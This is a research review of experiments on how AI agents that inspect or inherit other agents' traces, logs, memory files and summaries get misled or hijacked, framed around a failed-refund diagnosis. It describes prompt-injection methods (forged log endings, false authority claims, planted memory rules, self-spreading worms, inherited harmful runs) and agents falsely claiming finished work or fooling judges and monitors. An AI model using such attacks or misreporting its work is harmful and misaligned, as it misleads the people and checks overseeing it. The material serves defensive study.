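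Shah's results suggest that detectors also fail because timestamps and error codes make even an explicit command look routine. Microsoft's detector and an open-source one each caught 1 of the 32 texts, and Google's caught none. But the detectors recognized the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format.

### Where the agent meets the text

The same words can have very different effects depending on where an agent finds them. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that had to find why a software test was failing. The attacker controlled the service under test, which is much more access than an outsider has. The researchers put identical text in a help document, a log of the failure, or the service's live reply to the agent, and told the agent to look there. Each figure below comes from 45 trials.

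| Model | Document | Log | Live reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9% | 36% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 58% | 98% |

The log is the closest match for an agent reading a finished record, but a careful investigator often does more than read. If agent B repeated agent A's refund request to see what happens, it would receive a live reply, and live replies were by far the most dangerous in this experiment. Read-only access would prevent B from repeating the refund, but B might still query the service for information and get a live reply that way.

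The attack also worked on commercial coding agents, in 61 percent of trials on OpenAI's Codex and 59 percent on Anthropic's Claude Code. Three of the ten attacks rarely worked on either product, with success rates between 0 and 13 percent. When the researchers rewrote those three to sound more like ordinary diagnosis, the rates rose to between 33 and 73 percent. Some of the products' resistance had therefore depended on the attacks being worded suspiciously.

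A general warning that error messages might be unsafe helped little. The attack still succeeded in 95 percent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66 percent with GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of forbidden actions cut these rates to 6 and 11 percent, but the agents then completed only 61 and 21 percent of comparable legitimate requests.

One of the ten attacks was designed only to waste resources. Its text described repeated failures as normal and included an instruction to keep trying up to a set number of attempts. When that number was 100, successful attacks used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task. The experiments had no limit on the number of steps, so an operator could prevent much of this waste by setting one.

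### Agents that read security logs

Security teams use language models to sort alerts and summarize incidents, and the logs these models read largely record attackers' activity. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a model that had no tools. They planted text in 120 synthetic records of attacks and asked the model to classify the records, summarize them or recommend a response.

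Without defenses, blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, but false claims to speak for a security administrator did so in 68 percent of cases. When the model wrote summaries, text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a forged verdict, distorted 96 percent of them. The distorted summaries usually left out the attack or played it down and rarely called it harmless, so a supervisor checking only for false verdicts would miss nearly all of them. B's report on the refund case is closer to a summary than to a one-word classification, so the 96 percent figure is more relevant to it, though that figure comes from a single small and now old model, GPT-4o mini.

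Direct orders can work if the attacker also tampers with the format. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) tested agents that examine a hacked computer for evidence. A planted order told the agent to report that it had found no threat. The order followed characters that seemed to close the data record, so it appeared to be outside the evidence. Nakajima ran 50 trials for each combination of four models and four versions of the analyst's request. When the request set out fixed steps and an exact output format, the attack succeeded in 0 to 12 percent of trials. With looser requests, the success rate reached 100 percent for one model, although Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the attack in every trial with the most casual request.

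It is unclear how much of that protection came from the output format. Pandey and Bhujang also restricted the model to fixed answers, and false claims of authority still succeeded in 33 percent of classifications. Marking the log fields as untrusted data, without restricting the answers, had brought the figure down to 15 percent. Nakajima's strict request also prescribed the investigation's steps and asked for reasons, either of which could have helped.

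Nakajima recommends giving such agents fewer permissions and reports that a limited investigator role stops attacks that use the agent to run commands on the machines it examines. An attacker can still hide evidence or get the agent to blame a harmless program.

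## Experiments on agents that take up another agent's work, messages or memory

In the log experiments, an outsider wrote the planted text, which had to pass as part of an error record. The trace that agent B reads is mostly another model's plans, conclusions and tool calls. Several groups have tested what happens when one agent receives such material from another. In most of these tests, the recipient's job was to use the material rather than look for mistakes in it, so the results probably overstate the danger to an agent doing diagnosis.

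### Continuing a harmful run

Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20 (September 2026) to measure how often an agent continues harmful work that another agent has started. Its 20 scenarios involve ordinary office and technical work, such as refunds, software releases and medical messages. In each scenario the agent has four tools. Two inspect the case and reveal the rule that forbids the harmful action, one carries out that action, and one resolves the case safely.

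Wu and colleagues tested each model on every scenario under three conditions. In the normal condition, the model received a legitimate task. In the direct condition, a user asked it for the harmful action. In the third condition, it inherited a run in which another agent had received the same harmful request, used both inspection tools, and called the harmful tool but not yet received a result. The model's only new instruction was "Continue". The inherited runs came from a Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals. Wu and colleagues counted harm only if the tested model itself carried out the forbidden action, which they checked in a record that the agents could not alter.

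| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Some providers reject a history that ends in an unfinished tool call, so for two more models the researchers wrote the call as ordinary text. Harm rose from 60 to 100 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, accessed through a different provider, and from 21 to 53 percent for a model that a third party sold as GPT-5.5.

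Each percentage comes from about 20 single runs, so small differences mean little. The increase for DeepSeek in the table is hard to attribute to chance, because nine scenarios became harmful only after the handoff and none changed in the other direction (p = 0.004). For GLM-5.3, seven became harmful and none changed in the other direction (p = 0.016). The Qwen row shows very little, because Qwen is the same modified model that wrote the inherited runs and it already obeyed nearly every direct request. The GLM models are more informative. GLM-5.3 Flash carried out only 2 of 20 harmful requests from a user but 8 of 20 when the same requests arrived as work in progress, so a test of direct requests alone would have missed most of the harmful compliance.

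Wu and colleagues told the recipient to continue the work, not to diagnose it, and placed the inherited run in the recipient's own history as steps it had just taken. B would normally receive A's trace as material to examine, and with read-only access it would have no harmful tool to call. The 40 to 95 percent range is therefore not an estimate of how often B would go wrong. It applies more directly to an agent that has to repair a failed task and then finish it. If the shop asked B to find out why the refund failed and then complete it, B would be in much the same position as these recipients once it began completing the refund.

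### Cutting the record earlier

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues gave two of the models only the first part of each inherited run. The table shows how often the models took the harmful action after receiving roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the other agent's output.

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | Complete run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85% |

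Harm did not rise steadily with the length of the record. For GLM-5.3 Flash, harm depended on whether the fragment ended in a complete tool call. Of the 22 partial runs where the fragment did, 6 led to harm, compared with none of the 38 where it stopped in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. This finding is tentative because the cut changed both the length and the content of the record.

DeepSeek never resolved a case safely in these 60 runs. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved, so its zeros don't show resistance. GLM-5.3 Flash chose the safe tool in 7 of 20 runs after a quarter of the record, but in only 1 of 20 after three quarters.

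Wu and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why agents continue harmful work, but cannot separate their effects. The recipient may treat the earlier agent's plan as already approved, or it may tend to finish what is under way. A properly formatted tool call may influence the recipient more than the same idea in prose. Accurate observations earlier in the run may also make the wrong action that follows them seem better supported. This last possibility is the most relevant to B, because agent A did look up the customer's orders, and those correct results could make its choice of order look sound.

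### Requests from a peer agent

A request may also seem more legitimate because it comes from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this by trying to make agents install malware on a test machine. They put the harmful command in the agent's prompt, hid it in a document the agent retrieved to answer an ordinary question, or sent it through another agent. In the last case, one agent read the poisoned document but had no command-line access, so it asked another to run the command.

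The paper's figures changed considerably between versions. The table shows the share of models that ran the malware.

| How the command arrived | First version, 17 models | Latest version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 41% | 94% |
| In a retrieved document | 53% | 83% |
| From a peer agent | 82% | 100% |

The latest version adds two models and drops one, which is too small a change to explain the jump. The counting method probably contributes, because the researchers tried six wordings up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that failed on one attempt in ten would have an 85 percent chance of failing at least once in 18 attempts. The latest figures therefore show whether an attack can work on a model, but not how often it does.

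The new figures also weaken the paper's central claim, that models which refuse a command from a person or a document obey it when it comes from a peer. In the first version, 10 of 17 models resisted the command in the prompt, but only 3 resisted it from a peer. In the latest version, only three models resisted the command in any form. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B resisted it in the document, and Llama 4 resisted it in both the document and the prompt. All three ran the command when it came from a peer, but three models are little evidence for a general claim about trust between agents.

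Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents was the only thing that differed in the peer test. But the second agent also had a different job, which was to execute whatever the first agent sent and return the output. It also received only the command, without the suspicious text that had surrounded it in the document. The second agent may have obeyed because of its role or because the suspicious text was missing, rather than because it trusted another AI system.

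B does not take orders from A, so it has little in common with the second agent. It is more like the first agent, which read poisoned text, had no dangerous tools, and caused harm by asking another agent that had such tools to use them. The final answer would not necessarily reveal such an attack, since every system in the peer test still answered the user's question correctly while the malware ran.

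### What survives in a summary

Because traces are long, an inspecting agent may read a summary instead. Summarizing can remove whatever made the original text look suspicious and keep the part that influences the reader. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with hostile language, using simulated online discussions in which agents running GPT-4o mini replied in turn. The first agent was instructed to be hostile in one version of each discussion and constructive in the other. The later agents all had neutral instructions, and each saw the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion.

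A classifier scored the toxicity of every message and summary from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated anything below 0.5 as safe. They then looked only at replies that followed a safe summary and calculated

gap = average toxicity of replies in hostile discussions − average toxicity of replies in neutral discussions.

Summaries with safe scores could still be harmful. Across 200 pairs of discussions, every summary passed the filter, and those from hostile discussions scored 0.085 on average. The replies averaged 0.141 in hostile discussions and 0.001 in neutral ones, a gap of 0.140. A summary might report that the discussion had become heated, which contains no insult but could still lead the next agent to expect hostility.

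Much of the gap that Wang and colleagues first measured did not come from summaries alone, because each agent also saw the message it was answering, which could itself be hostile. When agents saw only the summary, the gap fell to 0.097, and average toxicity across all later messages rose by just 0.012. The effect also depends heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.015 even when agents saw both the message and the summary.

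When the researchers removed hostile messages before summarizing, the gap fell to 0.0004. It was still 0.086 when they instead rewrote toxic summaries afterward, because most summaries looked clean and the filter did not change them.

A summary of A's trace could leave out the customer's strangely technical complaint but keep the idea that the duplicate check is faulty. Early cleaning might not help much in that case. It worked in the experiment because the original messages were hostile openly enough for a classifier to find, whereas a plausible false cause looks harmless from the start.

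Summaries and notes can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agent relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. Agent A could likewise record its guess about the payment service as an outage, and B would read the note without seeing the earlier doubts.

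### Instructions planted in memory files

Coding agents often keep lasting instructions and notes in plain text files. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow a harmful rule in one of these files. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ordinary tasks in the workspace of a fictional software engineer.

One rule told the agent to add code that prints the user's private login key, supposedly for a license audit. Another told it to install an outdated software package with known security holes, and a third to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often each model complied in ten trials.

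| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With so few trials, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent. Each rule was also in a different file, so a difference between columns may come from the file rather than the rule.

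The two stronger models never exposed the key, but both usually installed the vulnerable package. The request to install it looked like normal project setup, much as the successful attacks in the log experiments looked like normal repair advice. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but its score of zero is misleading because it accepted the instruction without carrying it out. In one example, it moved the instruction into the file that agents in that workspace trust most and told the user to install the package.

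Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task in the middle. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60 percent of first sessions and 100 percent of last ones. The researchers think Haiku became less suspicious because it found its own earlier code, which already contained the harmful lines. An inspecting agent could make the same mistake if it took A's finished work as confirmation of A's instructions, even though those instructions had produced the work.

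Noticing one attack did not reliably make an agent alert to the next. Opus 4.7 never installed the vulnerable package after resisting the rule about the key, but it installed the package in 70 percent of trials after resisting the rule about the credit card.

Opus also tended to leave planted rules in place. It never exposed the key, but the rule about the key was still in the file at the end of every sequence in which the researchers repeated it. Opus could identify the credit card rule as a likely injection and offer to delete it, but it usually waited for the user to decide. The Codex models more often deleted the rule about the key themselves. A read-only inspector would have to leave planted text in place, as Opus tended to do. B could report a planted note in A's memory, but A would keep reading the note until someone with write access removed it.

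These experiments started with the rule already in the file. Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their memory files, but their attempts were early and they give no success rate. Other memory systems are easier to contaminate. Lin and colleagues cite one attack that placed malicious records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, and another that succeeded more than 80 percent of the time after contaminating less than 0.1 percent of the stored material.

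The results apply only partly to diagnosis, because the agents treated these files as their user's own rules, while B would read A's memory as evidence. But this difference depends on the setup, because Claude Code and Codex automatically load certain instruction files from the folder they work in. If an operator started B inside A's project folder to investigate a failure, B could load A's contaminated rules as its own before it began investigating.

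### A chain of four agents

Influence can also build up as work passes from agent to agent. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted content in a chain of four agents with the roles of planner, executor, specialist and validator. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied summaries.) In 100 runs without a defense, the share of contaminated output rose from 40 percent to 75 percent along the chain, even though the final agent had a checking role. That role makes it the closest of the four to B.

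How long the planted content lasted depended on its type. Wang tested Llama 3.1 8B over ten turns of conversation, with ten runs for each type. Planted instructions and preferences, such as always recommending Python, were still present in every run at the end. A planted style of signing off fell from 90 to 10 percent. From the start, the model rejected false facts that contradicted its training, such as a claim that Lyon is the capital of France. Two Qwen models accepted and kept false facts, so not all models have this protection.

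In Wang's explanation, a model can check a false fact against what it learned in training, but has nothing to check a preference against. If so, false claims about a private system should persist too. B learned the capital of France in training, but could not have learned there whether the shop's duplicate check broke after last week's update.

The effect also varied by task. Planted content affected 99 percent of answers in security analysis, 37 percent in information retrieval and 28 percent in code recommendation. Security analysis is the most similar of these to diagnosis, but Wang's scenarios were artificial and did not include an agent looking for another agent's mistake.

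When a model checked its own answer in the same contaminated context, the effect ranged from a 45 percent reduction in contamination to a 14 percent increase. Checking in a separate call without that context reduced contamination on all eight models tested, by 20 to 79 percent. This suggests that having read the contaminated material was part of why the models missed the problem. Checking every handoff against reference answers stopped the spread completely, but Wang had prepared the references before planting anything, and an investigator would rarely have such answers.

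Some of the study's other results deserve little weight. Wang withdrew several statistical tests, in some cases because the saved data could not reproduce them. One experiment that sounds directly relevant to B gave automated debuggers either standard logs or more detailed ones. The design determined in advance which events each log would contain, so the share of relevant events captured, 25 percent in the standard logs and 75 percent in the detailed ones, does not measure how well the debuggers worked.

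Removing a bad lesson may not undo its effects. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills, some of which were harmful. Deleting the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also deleting every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. If B writes lessons into a memory that other agents use, an operator would need to know which later lessons depended on each one.

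### Text that spreads itself

Two studies from 2024 showed early versions of self-spreading attacks. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied prompts that copy themselves from one language model to another. In *Agent Smith*, an image spread through the memories of simulated agents as they interacted in pairs.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three real open-source agent frameworks, which they did not name because the developers had not yet fixed the problem. They sent one message from an account without special permissions. The receiving agent saved the text in its files, reread it later during a scheduled routine, and passed it on through a shared chat channel. Without further human action, the text infected three agents in a row in each framework and also spread from one framework to another. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the text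 to an agent that could run commands, which then followed the attacker's directions.

The attack worked every time with both models tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. Zha and Wang leave detailed measurements to a later version of the paper. Their experiments show that this kind of spread is possible in working software, but are weak evidence of how often it would happen with current models.

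Zha and Wang describe the danger as a sequence of three events:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here W(f) is the writing of tainted text to a file f, R(f) is a later read that puts the file's contents into a model's context, A is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "comes before". They argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because the read changes the agent that decides what to do next. This is close to Biba's reasoning from 1977. But the sequence needs all three events, so the experiments support the narrower claim that reading is dangerous when the reader can then act.

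The last event may still be possible when B has read-only access to A's state, because B may be able to send messages to other agents and write to shared memory, both of which Zha and Wang count as high-risk actions.

The paper also reports that agents followed planted text more often when the framework loaded it into the user's message than when it loaded it into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but it gives no figures. An operator who pastes agent A's trace into the request to agent B is putting it in the riskier of the two places.

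Agents can also receive each other's text through unintended connections, which is one possible explanation for how OpenAI's agents came to share a message board in 2026. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for testing agents and found that some supposedly separate runs could exchange data. In one popular coding setup, two environments meant to be isolated shared a network by default, and a program in one could read a file served from the other. An inspecting agent in such an environment might encounter text from runs it was never asked to examine.

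### The cost of resistance

Making agents more suspicious can make them worse at working together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) studied malicious instructions that spread through several agents. According to Wu and colleagues, it found that defenses that reduced the spread could also impair collaboration.

Zha and Wang encountered a similar problem when they restricted agents' permissions. Turning off messaging stopped the planted text from spreading but left it in the first agent's files. Turning off file writing kept the text from persisting but not from spreading. Turning off both stopped the attack but also prevented the agents from doing their normal work.

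Many experiments measure only harm, which can make an agent that does nothing look safe, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did on the partial runs in RogueHandoff-20. An inspecting agent B that dismissed everything agent A had written would also do well on such a test. A fair test would need to measure both how often B repeats a planted cause and how often it finds the real one.

More checking between agents does not always reduce cooperation. Wu and colleagues cite work in which teams coped better with faulty members when agents could challenge each other's output or when an inspector reviewed their messages.

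## Experiments on agents that judge another agent from its reasoning

A judge that decides whether an agent finished its task usually sees the agent's actions, their results, and the reasoning the agent wrote in between. The agent cannot easily change what a website sent back, but it chooses every word of its reasoning. If the judge relies on that reasoning, the agent can influence the verdict without giving the judge any instruction. Agent B has the same problem when it reads agent A's account of why the refund failed.

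### Rewritten reasoning, unchanged actions

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Judge*, tested whether an agent's reasoning can sway a judge, using 800 recorded runs of web agents attempting tasks such as shopping, booking rooms and filling in forms. Each step of a run has a screenshot, a piece of reasoning and an action. The researchers had a language model rewrite all the reasoning and left the screenshots and actions unchanged. Since what the agent saw and did was the same, a judge that had correctly called a run a failure should have done so again.

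Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the tone, making the agent sound either confident or careful and methodical. The other three misrepresented the facts by inventing progress, blaming imaginary problems with the website, or redefining the task so that the agent's actions seemed to satisfy it.

Nine models that can read both text and images then judged each run a success or a failure. The judgment flip rate is the probability that a judge reverses a correct failure verdict after the rewriting:

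flip rate = P(success on the rewritten run | failure on the original run)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that a judge calls successes, and its change is

ΔFPR = FPR(rewritten runs) − FPR(original runs).

The published rates correspond to 360 failed runs and 440 successful ones. Given the original reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted 6.4 percent of the failed runs, or 23. Rewriting the reasoning raised that rate by 7.5 points to 13.9 percent, or about 50 runs. The 117 percent relative increase is modest in absolute terms.

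In one task, the agent had to find a hotel package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2 with breakfast and dinner. It clicked March 31 as the check-in date. In its original reasoning at that step, the agent wrote only that it needed to select March 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, caught the mismatch and judged the task a failure. The rewritten reasoning included the claim that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Later steps repeated this claim, and the last one added that the agent had found exactly the package requested. Gemini then judged the task a success and wrote that the agent had applied the required filters correctly, although the record still showed a click on March 31.

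The refund run has a similar structure. The wrong order number is visible in A's request to the payment service, but B has to compare it with the customer's message to see that it is wrong. If A states in its reasoning that it has already matched the lamp to the order, B may skip that comparison.

### Which judges held up

Rewriting the reasoning to claim progress that had not happened had the largest effect. It raised the false positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a relative increase of 70 to 100 percent. Confident wording alone added 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding wording had a relatively small effect.

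The judges o4-mini and GPT-5 mini held up better, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to their stronger understanding of the screenshots. A good score on ordinary runs did not predict how well a judge held up. On those runs, o4-mini and GLM-4.1V had similar F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86, where F1 combines the share of successes a judge finds with the share of its success verdicts that are right. But invented progress raised GLM-4.1V's false positive rate above 50 percent.

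Difficulty reading images was only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. B, which reads mostly text, would therefore still be affected.

Judges also accepted effort in place of a result. One agent, asked to list cruises through the Suez Canal, browsed a series of irrelevant pages and found none. When its rewritten reasoning described this as a systematic and exhaustive review, Gemini accepted finding no cruises as a valid outcome. This mistake seems especially likely in diagnosis, where "I checked everything and found no fault" is sometimes the right answer.

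The labels treated as correct verdicts in this experiment are uncertain. GPT-5 labeled 500 of the runs, and one person checked its labels on only 50 runs. The scores reported for two other models on that check imply that very few of the 50 were successes. The other 300 runs came from the AgentRewardBench benchmark. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert disagreed with 8 of 30 success labels sampled from that benchmark. Label errors could distort the absolute rates, but they matter less for the comparison before and after the rewriting, because Khalifa and colleagues used the same labels for both.

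### A live test

The rewriting experiment kept the agent's actions fixed, but an agent that writes misleading reasoning might also act differently. Khalifa and colleagues therefore also ran two live GPT-5 mini agents on the same 50 web tasks. They instructed one to report problems plainly and the other to sound like an expert and present any problem as minor.

The two agents completed almost the same number of tasks, but both judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9 points.

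Confident wording probably does not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 29 percent of failures in the larger experiment even with the original reasoning, so it would have overrated a plainly worded agent too. With 50 tasks, a difference of 20 points is only about ten verdicts. Still, a single change to an agent's instructions made the agent look better, and a company might make that change just to make its agents sound professional.

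### Warnings and rubrics

Khalifa and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One was a warning to base the verdict on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The other was a rubric that required the judge to first list the key points a successful run must meet. The table shows how well the warning worked against invented progress.

| Judge | False positive rate, original reasoning | Points added by invented progress | Points added with a warning |
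|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral 12B | 42% | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped most where the problem was already smallest. The rubric's effect was less consistent, and several judges still had increases of ten points or more under both remedies. Having a judge vote repeatedly on the same run also helped only a little. With 32 votes instead of 4, the relative increase in GPT-4o's false positive rate fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent.

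Measures that reduced the flip rate by 30 to 40 percent also lowered recall, the share of real successes that a judge recognizes, by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 440 successful runs, that is 44 to 88 more successes marked as failures. Withholding the reasoning altogether also lowered recall, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

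More specific criteria may work better. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, a judge scored traces against milestones written for each question. Plausible invented traces averaged 0.096 and genuine ones averaged 0.758, with no overlap between the two groups' scores. This was probably an easier test than Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, because the invented traces had no real run behind them, while in that experiment false statements were mixed with real actions. Milestones also require someone to know in advance what a correct run looks like, which is harder when B has to investigate an unfamiliar failure.

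### When reasoning helps the judge

The loss of recall suggests that reasoning contains useful evidence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how much judges gain or lose by seeing the reasoning. Judges assessed answers to factual questions, first without and then with the reasoning behind them. Only 23 percent of the answers were correct.

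The small model Qwen3-8B accepted about 50 percent of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from about 29 to 8 percent because it found errors in the reasoning. But it also rejected more of the correct answers, about 44 percent compared with 9 percent without the reasoning. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable writer, every judge accepted more answers, including the strong judges.

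Reading A's reasoning may therefore help a capable inspecting agent judge A when A is the weaker model, but hurt its judgment when A writes well. Tu and colleagues did not let their judges reason before answering, so an agent that thinks through a trace might do better than those judges did.

### Judges that can check for themselves

The judges described so far could only read a record. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a verifier that explores the application to see what an agent changed. Its false positive rate was 7.7 percent on Android tasks and 13.9 percent on desktop tasks, compared with 15.4 and 27.9 percent for a judge that read screenshots. Part of this advantage arose because the verifier declined to decide in about a fifth of cases, and an undecided case cannot be a false positive.

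A judge that can check an agent's work may still disregard what it finds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges an agent's full trace, along with tools for running code, querying databases and opening files. After recording each judge's verdict, they added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40 percent of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

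In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the run. With the note added, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but deferred to the supposed expert and failed the run.

Brown and colleagues used other models to classify why the judges changed their minds. In 67 to 75 percent of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped too early or invented evidence. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts slightly more often in longer investigations, but this may be because harder cases take longer and their verdicts are easier to overturn.

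A note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. This resembles the log experiments, where false explanations worked and open instructions did not. Confident wording and a prestigious source also strengthened the effect, but even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

The note had the most effect in the judge's instructions or in a closing message from the user, and about half as much inside the trace. In the refund case, even an honest mistake in the ticket that opens the investigation ("engineering has confirmed a payment outage") could therefore mislead B more than the same claim in A's notes.

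Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A false note can mislead a judge that was right, but a note can also correct a judge that was wrong, so they measured both effects.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning about earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Written advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
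| Required evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of failure verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, and better than the warning in Khalifa and colleagues' study did for most judges. The researchers wrote the one-line warning knowing what the false note would look like, so it would probably be less effective against an unfamiliar note. Losing the corrections matters less than it seems to, because only about a third of them came from better investigation. In the rest, the judge had reached the right verdict without good grounds.

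### False accounts without an attacker

Khalifa and colleagues had to create most of their misleading reasoning, but agents also produce misleading accounts unprompted. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In 45 percent of failed airline cases and 48 percent of failed retail cases, the agent told the customer it had done something it had not, such as issue a refund. Agent A makes the same kind of false claim when it tells the customer that the money is on its way.

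Five judges were poor at catching false successes. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.64. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a checklist of completion criteria made no difference. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83, but agents could fool it too by changing their wording. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in 20 to 25 percent of cases.

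Newer models still do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

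These findings apply to B as well as to A, since B's job is to review a long record. B might read part of the trace, miss the wrong order number and report that it had checked everything. An engineer would then have two confident but unreliable accounts of the same failure.

A judge's own explanation may not reveal what influenced it. In *Context Over Content*, researchers told judges that low scores would lead to the model under review being retrained or shut down. Detection of unsafe content fell by up to 9.8 points, and the judges never mentioned those consequences in their written reasoning. *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* (Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that text in a monitored model's output can also sway the model that monitors it.

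### Judges from the same model family

A company that runs A and B on the same model, or on two models from one developer, has a further reason for concern, because a judge may favor answers from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families make 9,312 choices between pairs of written answers. They compared different judges on the same answers, since a judge's preference for its own family could simply reflect better writing. Qwen's answers, for instance, received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent on average from the other three.

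All four families showed this preference, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. It remained when the researchers controlled for human opinions of the answers. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61 percent. *Play Favorites* (2025), an older study, found the same tendency in Claude and GPT judges.

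The preference is real but small compared with the judges' other weaknesses. In the same experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55 percent of pairs. The judges also compared finished answers, while B reads another agent's reasoning, so a familiar style might matter more or less to B.

Labels alone have a weaker effect than the text. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven other participants agreed on. The models switched to it from their own answer in 13.3 percent of trials when the participants had no labels, and in 16.7 percent when labels placed them in the model's own group. The increase was not statistically significant for labels naming the same model family. Asking the models to reason first cut the unlabeled figure to 6.7 percent and removed most of the differences between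 groups.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, reports that nine leading judges share so many errors that they amount to about two independent votes. Showing judges one another's answers could make matters worse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled models more effectively than peers who agreed on the right answer corrected them.

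### A wrong verdict and a hijacked reader

A hijacked B works toward the attacker's goal, for example by sending out customer records. A misled B still does the job the shop gave it but reaches the wrong answer. It opens the right files, uses only the tools it should, and returns a report in the expected form.

The difference affects which safeguards help. Taking away B's tools limits the damage from a hijacking, but B still has to write a report, and a wrong diagnosis does its damage through that report. As in the log experiments, a filter that looks for instructions finds none. An operator watching B for unusual behavior would see an ordinary investigation.

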